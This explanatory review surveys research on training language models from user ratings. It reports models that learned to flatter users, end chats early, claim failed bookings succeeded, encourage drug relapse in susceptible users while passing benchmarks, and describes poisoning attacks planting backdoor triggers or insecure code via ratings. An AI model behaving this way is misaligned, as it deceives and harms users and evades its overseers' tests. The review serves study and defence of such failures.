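Users reacted to about 0.1% of messages, so the 28% rise amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 1% to 19%. The version with the highest rate of hearts had the lowest helpfulness score, as judged by a reward model that had learned from trained annotators.

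After training on Love reactions, the model's answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the higher weight sometimes ended chats for no reason. For example, when one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye every time.

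The cause was in the ratings, because users often leave a heart as they finish a chat, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Reinforcement learning exploited this pattern, but a model trained with filtered SFT would learn it too. If the model exactly matched the mix of messages that got hearts, the share of its answers with "bye" would rise from 0.72% to 1.4% after one round and to 2.9% after two, which is slightly higher than the share in Meta's most aggressive run.

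The classifier also gave low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely love being refused. Removing unsafe examples from its training data helped only marginally, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to discourage unsafe answers. A team that trains directly on exported ratings has no such reward, so it has to include good refusals in the training file.

### Four biases in thumbs data

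Meta's other production study, *CharacterFlywheel*, covers fifteen versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta combined supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, using reward models that learned mainly from trained annotators. Meta's goal was engagement, which it measured by how many people used the characters (breadth) and how much they used them (depth).

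Meta also trained models to predict users' thumbs ratings and found four biases in those models. The last column relates each bias to the support team's export.

| What users do | What the predictor learns | What direct training could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the thumb on a clarifying question and rate the final answer | To prefer long answers to questions | To guess instead of asking which item the customer means |
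| Rate while saying goodbye | To prefer thanks and good wishes | To end chats early and warmly |
| Give some activities a much better ratio of thumbs than others | To recognise the activity instead of the quality | To avoid normal answers on unpopular topics |
| Rate the mood of the whole chat | To score earlier messages | To repeat a weak last answer that followed a good one |

Side-by-side votes avoid most of the damage from the last two habits, because both answers share the same topic and earlier messages. They don't help with the first two, since a user who wants a quick result may still choose a confident guess over a question, and a warm farewell over a plain one.

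The twelfth version shows that a model can score well with its reward model without people liking it more. The reward model for user traffic scored its answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal testers' chats, the corresponding figure was 43.7%. In the live test, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. The model had also begun to overuse emojis. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%.

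The main reward came from annotators' comparisons, so thumbs were probably not the main cause of this failure. It is better evidence about over-optimisation than about users' ratings. Still, Meta gave both the failure and the four biases as reasons to keep predicted thumbs out of reinforcement learning.

Predicted thumbs ratings still help to rank candidate answers, along with a prediction of whether the user will continue the chat. The top-ranked answer to each prompt goes into the next round of supervised fine-tuning if it scores well enough.

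Ranking limits the damage because it can only select from answers that a model already writes. Picking the best of four can make an answer at most four times as common in the selected data as among the candidates. A farewell that appears in 0.72% of answers could reach at most 2.9% in one round, however highly the predictor scores it. In reinforcement learning, only the drift penalty limits the increase. Repeated rounds of ranking can still add up, so the limit gives more time to notice a problem but doesn't remove it.

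**Recent prompts worked better than old ones.** Meta trained two copies of the same model with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from the latest version's chats and the other on prompts from earlier versions' chats. In a live test, the copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more engagement breadth. Both copies wrote fresh answers during training, so old answers can't explain the difference. But each prompt contains the whole conversation so far, including the old model's messages, so prompts go out of date too. The test measured engagement, and the gain in accuracy for a support assistant could be much smaller.

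A model can also pick up habits from the earlier messages in its prompts. In another experiment, Meta removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model imitated the style of earlier messages in the chat. A team that wants to remove a habit therefore has to check the prompts in its training file as well as the rated answers.

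### Simulated users who reward manipulation

Both Meta studies used reward models and reinforcement learning. Williams and colleagues tested a direct method, repeated rounds of KTO, with users simulated by another language model. Most experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024 that almost always behaved well before training.

| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the assistant learned |
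|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs again | To encourage it |
| Booking | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step | Taking the step and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. Preliminary tests with a variant of expert iteration, another training method, gave similar results, so KTO wasn't the root cause. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned the same behaviour.

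Most people in therapy don't want encouragement to use drugs, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy setting with only a small share of susceptible users. When 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the assistant learned to give it to them and behaved properly with the other 98%. It recognised the susceptible users from background information in the prompt. In the main version, this information hinted that the user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the assistant also learned to target susceptible users without such hints.

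A large majority of sensible ratings offers little protection here, because the best answer under KTO, as under full RLHF, depends on the prompt. If something in the prompt distinguishes the 2%, the model can please them without losing approval from the rest. Similarly, a support assistant that reads customers' order histories might learn to promise exceptions to those who have often complained, if they rate the promise highly and don't later report that the shop broke it.

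The obvious safeguards only partly worked. Williams and colleagues first mixed public safety data into every round of training. Even when this made up three quarters of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the models' results on safety benchmarks, so a team might have thought the problem was solved.

GPT-4o mini then read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. One version of this filter used a general instruction, another a list of principles, and a third a five-point scale of harm, while a fourth used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but none of the four versions was consistently best. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned instead to discourage people from travelling, for example by mentioning bad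 weather. The filter detected lies more easily than suspicious changes of subject. In the therapy and politics settings, the models learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

Standard tests also missed much of the damage. Benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy, including Sharma and colleagues' own, often showed no change after training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. General benchmarks rarely contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. The model's written reasoning didn't reliably reveal the problem either, since it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

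These experiments show what the incentive can produce, but they give little evidence of how often it does so in real products. No real people gave ratings, and Williams and colleagues admit that the setting with risky advice is unrealistic. They also kept training until satisfaction stopped rising, while the support team's single pass over 1,400 thumbs ratings applies far less optimization pressure. The booking example from Williams and colleagues transfers most easily to ordinary business use, because it requires only a failure that customers can't see, not vulnerable users.

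### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o exposed hundreds of millions of people to sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

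OpenAI had trained the model using full RLHF with several rewards, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this reward probably contributed to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

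Changes that are harmless individually can combine this way. Suppose the main reward scores an honest correction one point above a flattering answer, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4 points. With any one change, the correction still leads by 0.6 points, so a team that tests the changes one at a time would approve all of them. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and training makes it more common.

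Days earlier, a shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That addresses the problem of users rating responses before they see the consequences, but a user who never discovers an error can remain satisfied with the response for years.

Neither account gives separate results for each change, so it's unclear how much harm the thumbs ratings did. Later research makes it plausible that memory also contributed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models in 2026 and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, without any further training. The ratings also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. The small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI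 gave their approval more weight than the doubts of expert testers who thought that something felt slightly off.

### What approval still measures well

OpenAI still described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as often useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. That seems right for errors that users can see, such as an answer to a different question, a broken link or three paragraphs where one sentence would do.

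Meta's Love classifier, whose scores had a 0.95 correlation with live Love reactions, is the strongest evidence that ratings contain a stable signal. But none of the ten model versions compared had been trained directly on Love reactions, so the figure doesn't show how well the classifier works once a model is trained to exploit it. The correlation also measures only how well the classifier predicts Love reactions. The classifier was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues considered it useful mainly for improving tone and style.

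Reactions also correlated with retention, meaning whether new users were still active in their second week. A 10-percentage-point higher share of Love reactions on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs up. The same increase in thumbs down was associated with 7% lower odds. This suggests that ratings reflect something more lasting than a moment's mood. It doesn't show that better-rated answers made people stay, since people who already like a product may both rate it well and return to it.

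User approval is best used to choose among answers that have already passed another test. The support team could first check the 400 liked answers against the returns policy, drop the wrong ones, and train on the rest for their clarity and tone. It should also remove correct refusals from the 1,000 disliked answers, so that KTO doesn't teach the model to avoid them. The other disliked answers are worth reading one by one, because they point to failures that a reviewer might not think to look for.

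An AI model that checks answers needs careful instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning against AI judges whose rubrics either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by 3 percentage points compared with suppressing them. The support team should therefore give its judge the returns policy, ask only whether the answer matches it, and let customers judge whether the answer was kind.

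## What has training on user feedback improved, and for how long?

The most useful experiment for the support team would be to train a current model directly on its own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, without a reward model, and test it on new users. In the closest studies, researchers instead infer approval from users' next messages, have a stronger model write the answers to learn from, or simulate the users. They report the clearest gains in style and instruction following, and weaker gains in knowledge and reasoning. In the one study with months of retraining, gains lasted only when the true outcome determined what the model learned.

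### What corrections add to a verdict

*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) compared the effects of training two chatbots on several kinds of feedback. Both chatbots had about 3 billion parameters and are now obsolete. Paid crowdworkers judged every answer good or bad. If an answer was bad, they also supplied a better answer, a better search query or the search result the bot should have used. The table shows the share of answers that crowdworkers judged good after each kind of training.

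| Training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Verdicts only | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Corrected answers | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to single steps, such as search queries | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Verdicts and corrections to single steps | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Verdicts alone helped both bots. The result in that row comes from DIRECTOR, which gives the model a second output that estimates how well each possible next token suits a good answer. The software combines this estimate with the token's ordinary probability. DIRECTOR needs no separate reward model, but it changes how the software picks tokens, so the result doesn't carry over directly to KTO or filtered SFT. Adding corrections to single steps helped more, probably because the corrections show where an answer went wrong. With both kinds of feedback, the share of SeeKeR's answers harmed by a poor search query fell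 from 11.9% to 7.8%.

Customers won't fill in such a form after every answer, but some put a correction in their next message. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained on these messages without ratings, preference pairs or a reward model. Their method, SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), computes the probability of each token in the logged answer twice, once from the original prompt x and once with the user's next message o added to it:

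A_i = log( π(y_i | x, o, y₁, …, y_i₋₁) / π(y_i | x, y₁, …, y_i₋₁) )

Training makes tokens with a positive value more probable and tokens with a negative value less probable. For example, if the assistant answers "Yes, within 30 days" and the customer replies "Your website says 14," adding her reply to the prompt might lower the probability of "30" from 0.6 to 0.06. That gives "30" a value of −2.3, while the value for "Yes" stays near zero. A thumbs down would have counted against the whole sentence. If her next message is about something else, adding it to the prompt hardly changes the token probabilities, and the model learns almost nothing from it.

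The method could use many of the support team's 98,600 unrated chats, but it relies on the model to interpret each message. A model that readily changes its answers when customers object would also learn from objections to correct answers.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 real ChatGPT conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected because many contain complaints or requests for changes. The table shows benchmark scores before and after training for three of the four models. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. Arena-Hard v2 uses an AI judge to compare answers to difficult requests.

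| | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 3 7B (DPO version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 50.4 → 51.8 |
| IFEval | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 80.2 → 80.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, maths and code | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 8.2 → 10.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the changes are small. OLMo's gain on IFEval is one prompt out of 541. The fourth model, an earlier version of OLMo 3, gained less than one point on every test. The choice of conversations also mattered. When Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 random conversations from the same source, Qwen3 8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 instead of 2.6, and lost 0.6 points in maths and code.

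### How much of the gain comes from the users?

Scores can rise after training on user data for reasons unrelated to what users thought. We can estimate the size of this effect from Shi and colleagues' experiment.

WildFeedback is a set of about 20,000 preference pairs built from WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their logs. GPT-4 searched 148,715 conversations for messages that expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and found some in 12.8% of them. It then summarised what each user seemed to want, such as shorter answers. In each pair, the rejected answer is the one that displeased the user, and GPT-4 wrote the chosen answer using the summary as instructions. In a second version of the dataset, the model being trained wrote both answers and received the summary only for the chosen one. No user saw the chosen answers,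 so the pairs reflect GPT-4's inference about what would have pleased them.

Shi and colleagues trained three small models from 2024, first with SFT on the chosen answers and then with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same models on questions from UltraFeedback. The answers came from the same writers, but GPT-4 picked the better one without user feedback. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

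| | Phi 3 | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.3% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| User feedback, GPT-4's answers | 34.9% | 34.2% | 39.4% |
| No user feedback, GPT-4's answers | 32.5% | 32.2% | 40.6% |
| User feedback, the model's own answers | 29.0% | 30.1% | 42.6% |
| No user feedback, the model's own answers | 27.2% | 28.8% | 38.3% |

Training with user feedback added an average of 9.7 points across the three models and both kinds of answers, and training without it added 8.0. Most of the gain therefore came from GPT-4's writing and judging. The remaining 1.7 points may not come from the feedback either, because the two datasets contain different questions. A run on WildChat's questions without the summaries would have separated the effect of the feedback from the effect of the questions.

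The feedback made more difference on questions like those in the training data. Shi and colleagues set aside 540 tasks from users who were not in the training set. On these, GPT-4 preferred the Llama model trained on user feedback in 45.5% of cases and the one trained without it in 38.8%. When GPT-4 also received a summary of what the user had wanted, it preferred the feedback-trained model in 50.8% of cases. This test is closer to what a product team cares about than AlpacaEval 2 is. But the researchers had chosen tasks on which users wanted similar things, and human reviewers agreed with GPT-4's verdicts only 57% of the time, compared with 63% for agreement with one another.

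Fine-tuning on logged answers without using the feedback on them can make a model worse. When Kleine Buening and colleagues ran plain SFT on all the answers in their logged conversations, Qwen3 4B fell from 37.9 to 18.9 on AlpacaEval 2, from 81.9 to 73.2 on IFEval and from 58.1 to 51.2 on MMLU-Pro. Older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4) had written those answers, and users had shown dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Filtered SFT on a current model's own liked answers would avoid both problems, but this experiment gives no evidence that it would improve the model.

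### Noisy feedback or a poor judge?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from much the same data. They used GPT-4o-mini to find approving and complaining messages in WildChat and a second public log, then used these messages in several ways to train two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. The table shows the results for one of the models, Vicuna, trained with WildChat data.

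| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| KTO on the logged answers, liked or disliked | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| SFT on GPT-4o-mini's answers to random questions | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| SFT on its answers to questions that had drawn complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, with the complaint shown to GPT-4o-mini | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Across both models and both logs, showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised the MT-Bench score in three of four comparisons and lowered the WildBench score in all four. MT-Bench consists of 80 short questions, each with a follow-up, and WildBench uses longer and more complex requests from real users. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning from complaints trains a model to guess at unstated wishes, which may help when a question is vague but hurt when the request already states everything the user wants.

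KTO is the closest of these methods to training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it improved Vicuna only slightly. However, the labels it used from GPT-4o-mini were poor. When Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with conversations they had annotated in full, only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36% of the real cases. Ratings don't have to be detected in text, so KTO's weak result may be due more to the difficulty of that detection than to any weakness of ratings.

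Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blamed the evaluation instead. They had a model revise the answers users had complained about in 1,000 real conversations, once with the complaint in its prompt and once without. An AI judge that was shown the complaint then decided whether each revision had fixed the issue.

| | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
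|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3 8B | 26% | 53% |

The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also compared the two revisions directly, this time without seeing what the user had said. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the issue, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3 8B. In the remaining cases, it chose the unfixed answer or called a tie. In a related test with planted errors, revisions made without feedback contained more style changes and fewer substantive ones, and the judge seems to have favored the style changes.

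The percentages for real complaints are rough, because human reviewers agreed only weakly with the judge on whether a revision had fixed the issue (Cohen's kappa was 0.24). A revision can also do what a user asked and still be wrong. The planted errors are a cleaner test because the right answer is known. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model damage good answers, for instance by swapping cause and effect or by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every user. With feedback that explained the fix, Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6% of these errors, compared with 86.3% without feedback, and Qwen3 8B repaired 77.9%, compared with 42.7%. Reviewers agreed well with the judge on the planted errors (kappa was 0.81).

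For a team with thumbs-up/down ratings, the most informative variant used feedback that indicated only that the answer was wrong. This raised the repair rate by 3.4 points for the large model and 10.3 for the small one, about a third of the gain from feedback that explained the fix, so an optional comment box next to the thumbs-down button is well worth having.

All of these figures come from revising answers without training the model on the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the same pattern after training but did not test it. They had also removed 52% of the real complaints because these applied only to the person who made them. If one user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a model trained on her correction might start giving everyone vegan recipes.

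A judge that overlooks corrections explains part of the disagreement. When Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare rewritten answers directly, the version written with the complaint won 19% of the time if the reward model wasn't given the complaint and 48% if it was. But a general bias against feedback can't explain why training on complaints raised the score on one benchmark and lowered it on the other, because they used GPT-4 as the judge on both.

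There is also evidence that the signal in the chats is good and that training on a fixed file wastes much of it. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used follow-up messages to label 186,000 answers from WildChat and trained a reward model on them. The model matched or beat reward models trained on ordinary preference pairs on several benchmarks. With the same amount of data, a reward model trained on ten times as many users did better, which supports capping the number of ratings per user.

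The support team would not train a reward model, so these results are useful here as evidence about the feedback. Peng and colleagues then used the reward model to choose pairs for training Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. With pairs fixed in advance, the average over six benchmarks rose only from 58.1 to 58.6. With pairs made from fresh answers during training, it rose to 62.6. The fixed pairs did add 2.2 points on IFEval, so instruction following may be easier to improve with fixed pairs than the other skills are.

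### How long do the gains last?

Most of these studies test a model once, soon after training. Xu and colleagues added a second round with feedback on their improved chatbots, and an automatic score for overlap with reference answers rose from 20.9 to 21.5 on unfamiliar tasks. Kleine Buening and colleagues ran 1,500 exchanges with a simulated user whose preferences increased from one to three. The model learned each new preference and still followed the earlier ones. It also adapted when another simulated user's preferred style changed from concise and casual to detailed and professional.

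Kongsilp followed small models for much longer, in 127 runs of up to a year. In most of them, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters handled 30 requests a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and a simulated user responded to each attempt in words. Every night, the software ran SFT on the attempts a judge had accepted and on recent examples from earlier nights. The model could retry a rejected attempt, and if the judge accepted the second one, the two attempts formed a preference pair for DPO. A regular test on 50 other requests gave a score from 0 to 100.

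The main difference between the runs was how the software chose the attempts to learn from.

| What decided which attempts to learn from | Day 7 | Day 14 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 62 | 63 | 61 after a year |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | – | 42 | – |
| The model's own judgement | 55 | 27 | – |
| The model's own judgement, with the user's words | 45 | 23 | 5 after a year |
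| A separate model that read the user's reaction | – | 45 | 15 after 60 days |
| No training | – | 14 | – |

The figures after a year come from separate runs, and the row for the separate model from runs with more lifelike users.

Models that judged their own work learned quickly and then lost most of what they had gained. Neither changing the design of the trained add-on nor allowing more time prevented this. The true-outcome runs also differed in using no second attempts and no DPO, which may explain some of the gap.

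The row for stated verdicts is the closest to a clear thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a user who knows the outcome. Those runs learned from at most seven attempts in two weeks, none of them failures. Three of the five reached scores between 54 and 61, and the other two stayed at 14 and 19. A handful of good examples was sometimes enough because the model was learning a simple skill, finishing the purchase. Before training, it bought something in 19% of the tests and otherwise usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before (63 points out of 100, compared with 67 before training).

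A few bad examples were enough to undo this improvement. An earlier version of the separate model scored users as satisfied when they had politely given up. One simulated user asked for loafers, got none, thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left, and the model gave this reaction the top score. Three of the five runs with this version trained on one to three such failures on the first night. Their scores dropped to between 0 and 3 and never recovered.

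Kongsilp then had the reader first decide whether a reaction gave a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of surrenders and polite complaints that it mistook for success from 15.8% to 1.0%. That may overstate the improvement, because the new version was built after the failure and its instructions included a nearly identical reaction as a worked example. Four of the five runs with the new version stayed close to the true-outcome runs for two weeks. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their examples were failures. They had trained on about two attempts a day, compared with 20 in the true-outcome runs. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few examples caused the decline, and proposes a run that uses true outcomes but only two examples a day.

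Over two weeks, runs with a larger share of failures among their training examples tended to end with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81 across 97 runs, and −0.61 without the true-outcome runs. This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has stopped buying can supply only failures. The first night is a fairer comparison, since all the runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a separate reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned from any example.

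The support team would train monthly on hundreds of ratings, so a single polite thumbs up would matter far less. But if the team trains each version on ratings of the previous one, mistakes can build up in the same way, so a good result after the first month doesn't guarantee one after the sixth.

### Raters who can't see the outcome, and successes that are all alike

Kongsilp's last experiment, the customer-service task whose customers can't see the database, used the τ²-bench benchmark. The experiment trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters with airline and retail customers for 30 days. The table shows the percentage of test tasks the model completed before and after training, averaged over three runs.

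| Attempts chosen by | Airline | Retail | Telecom (never practised) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 | 23 → 13 |
| The customer's reaction | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 | 23 → 4 |

The reader interpreted the customers correctly, but 80% of the training examples came from customers sincerely thanking the assistant when it had failed. One customer asked the assistant to cancel all upcoming flights and called the result perfect, although the assistant had not done so.

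Training on true outcomes also lowered the overall score, even though every example was correct. About three quarters of the examples came from airline tasks, where the small model succeeded most often, and it seems to have lost skills that the examples did not cover. The tests are small, and Kongsilp did not run an untrained model alongside, so the change in retail could be noise. The drop in telecom is less likely to be noise, because it also occurred in all three true-outcome runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Filtered SFT on liked answers risks the same loss of skills, so if most thumbs up go to delivery questions, the team should add checked answers on refunds to the file.

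Two other systems learn from people who can check what they judge. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a customer-support system that learns from the staff who use its suggestions. During live conversations, staff mark which answer they prefer, whether they used it and why, which retrieved documents were relevant and what information was missing. The paper reports that a US pilot significantly improved retrieval, helpfulness, citation correctness and the share of suggestions that staff used. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes repeated rounds of DPO, without a reward model, on users' explicit feedback about recommended posts, supplemented by AI judgements. Adding DPO to SFT raised accuracy from 74.9% to 79.4% on posts that matched what the user had asked for. Users can see whether a post fits their request, but this model scores posts rather than writing answers.

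### What to expect from a first round

User feedback on safety most clearly needs correcting before training. Peng and colleagues found 572 complaints about correct refusals among their 186,000 labels. With these corrected, their reward model preferred the refusal in 90.4% of test cases where refusing was right, compared with 28.5% without the correction. But its accuracy on harmless requests that deserved an answer fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

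| | What to expect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | A quick change towards whatever users reward | After 200 exchanges, a simulated user preferred Kleine Buening and colleagues' tuned model over 95% of the time. Love reactions rose in Meta's live tests, which used full RLHF. |
| Format | Probably a small gain | Untested separately. IFEval includes format rules, and scores there rose slightly. |
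| Recurring visible errors | A gain if users can see the error, and a larger one if they explain it | Poor search queries became rarer in Xu and colleagues' chatbots. Kongsilp's model learned to complete purchases, but kept the skill for a year only with true outcomes. |
| Instruction following | A small gain, with some risk on long, detailed requests | IFEval rose by 0.2 to 1.3 points with SDPO. WildBench scores fell when Liu and colleagues added the content of complaints. |
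| Factual accuracy | Little change in general knowledge | MMLU-Pro moved by −0.1 to +0.8 points with SDPO. Accuracy about a company's own products and policies is untested. |
| Reasoning | Little change from a fixed file | With fixed pairs, Peng and colleagues' model gained 0.7 points on GSM8K and lost 1.0 on a harder mathematics test. |
| Safety | A loss, unless the team protects correct refusals | DPO on Chatbot Arena votes sharply lowered Tülu 2's safety score. A safety gain from users' ratings alone is untested. |

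## How can ratings be abused, and what private data do they carry?

A thumbs-up button lets anyone who can open the chat window change the model a little. If 20 people agree to give a thumbs up to the same kind of false answer, they supply 5% of the support team's 400 thumbs up. Their share is this large because so few other customers press the button. If all 80,000 satisfied customers had pressed it, their share would have been 0.025%.

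Corrections for sparse ratings can increase the effect of false ones. Inverse-propensity weighting counts each thumbs up as 200 chats, so 20 false ones would count as 4,000 chats. Under KTO's recommended weights, the same 20 would carry as much weight as 50 to 75 thumbs down.

### What one persistent user can teach a model

Deliberately corrupting training data is called poisoning. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could do this with ratings alone. The simulated attacker could choose the questions and the ratings, but the model wrote every answer. The attacker asked questions that sometimes led the model to give a false or harmful answer, and rated those answers positively.

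The researchers mixed 200 of these ratings with 1,800 ordinary examples from UltraFeedback and trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, with KTO. The table shows how often the tuned model gave the attacker's answer to plain questions.

| What the attacker promoted | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 5% | 65% | No clear effect |
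| False financial news | 34% | 81% | No clear effect |
| Code that skips a security check | – | 53% | 60% |

General ability, measured on a short version of the MMLU exam, hardly changed, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

The result for code is the most worrying, because customers ask open-ended questions. The model could already write insecure code, so the ratings only had to make it more common. Teaching the model a new false claim was much harder. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 training examples, the model repeated the claim in only 16% of its answers to open-ended questions.

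DPO was also much less affected than KTO. It produced the false claim about the animal in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but the gap between DPO's 11% and KTO's 65% suggests that the training method matters a good deal.

Ordinary ratings diluted the attack surprisingly little. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still picked the false financial news 73% of the time. The researchers explain that the attacker's ratings all push the model in one direction, while ratings on other subjects push it in unrelated directions and don't cancel them. If so, the support team is better protected on common questions, such as those about return periods, where hundreds of customers rate the answers. On a rare question, such as whether the shop repairs umbrellas, the attacker's ratings may be the only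 ones.

The experiment doesn't show that 20 thumbs up would be enough. The smallest number reported to have a clear effect was 100, and the simulation included no honest ratings of the same questions.

### How little poisoned data is enough?

The lowest poisoned share for DPO comes from Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* They trained three 7-billion-parameter models on about 42,500 of Anthropic's preference pairs about harmlessness, after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in some of them. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, about 212, was enough to make a model noticeably more harmful.

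That figure applies only under two conditions that favour the attacker. First, the attacker plants a backdoor by adding a trigger phrase to the poisoned prompts, so that the model misbehaves when the phrase appears. Second, the attacker knows which pairs would do the most damage if reversed. The researchers found these pairs using a model they had first trained on the clean data. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the resulting answers from 1 to 5.

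| Poisoned pairs, with a trigger | Harm rating for Llama 2 7B after five passes |
|---|---|
| 0.5%, chosen at random | 2.26 |
| 4%, chosen at random | 3.43 |
| 0.5%, chosen with inside knowledge | 3.42 |

Without a trigger, the attack needed far more data. Poisoning 25% of the pairs, even when they were chosen with inside knowledge, had about the same effect as poisoning 50% at random. The most damaging pairs also differed between models. Llama's had almost no overlap with those of the other two, so an outsider can't easily find them by studying a different model.

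A customer can put a trigger phrase in her own question, but she can't reverse other people's ratings. The 0.5% figure therefore applies better to a dishonest employee or contractor than to a customer. The models also became easier to poison with more passes through the data and with a lower β, which is another reason to keep training runs short and the model close to the reference model.

Theoretical results also differ between insiders and outsiders. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites a proof that an attacker who can only add pairs must add a number proportional to the dataset's size. The proof concerns an attacker who wants to replace the model's whole behaviour, so it need not contradict Hillel and colleagues, who found that the absolute number matters most. Someone who wants to change the answer to one rare question has much less honest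 data to outweigh.

An attacker can reverse existing labels. Yang, Xu and Lai showed that, in the simplified models they studied, the effect of each reversal is fixed in advance and depends only on β and on how different the two answers are. In the worked pair from the DPO section, the correct label pushes the model towards the chosen answer with a strength of 0.5 before training and 0.35 after some training. The reversed label would push it the other way with a strength of 0.5 before training and 0.65 after, so the total swing is 1 in both cases. An attacker can use this to plan which labels to reverse, and a defender can use it to work out which pairs need the most protection.

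### Documented attacks on feedback systems

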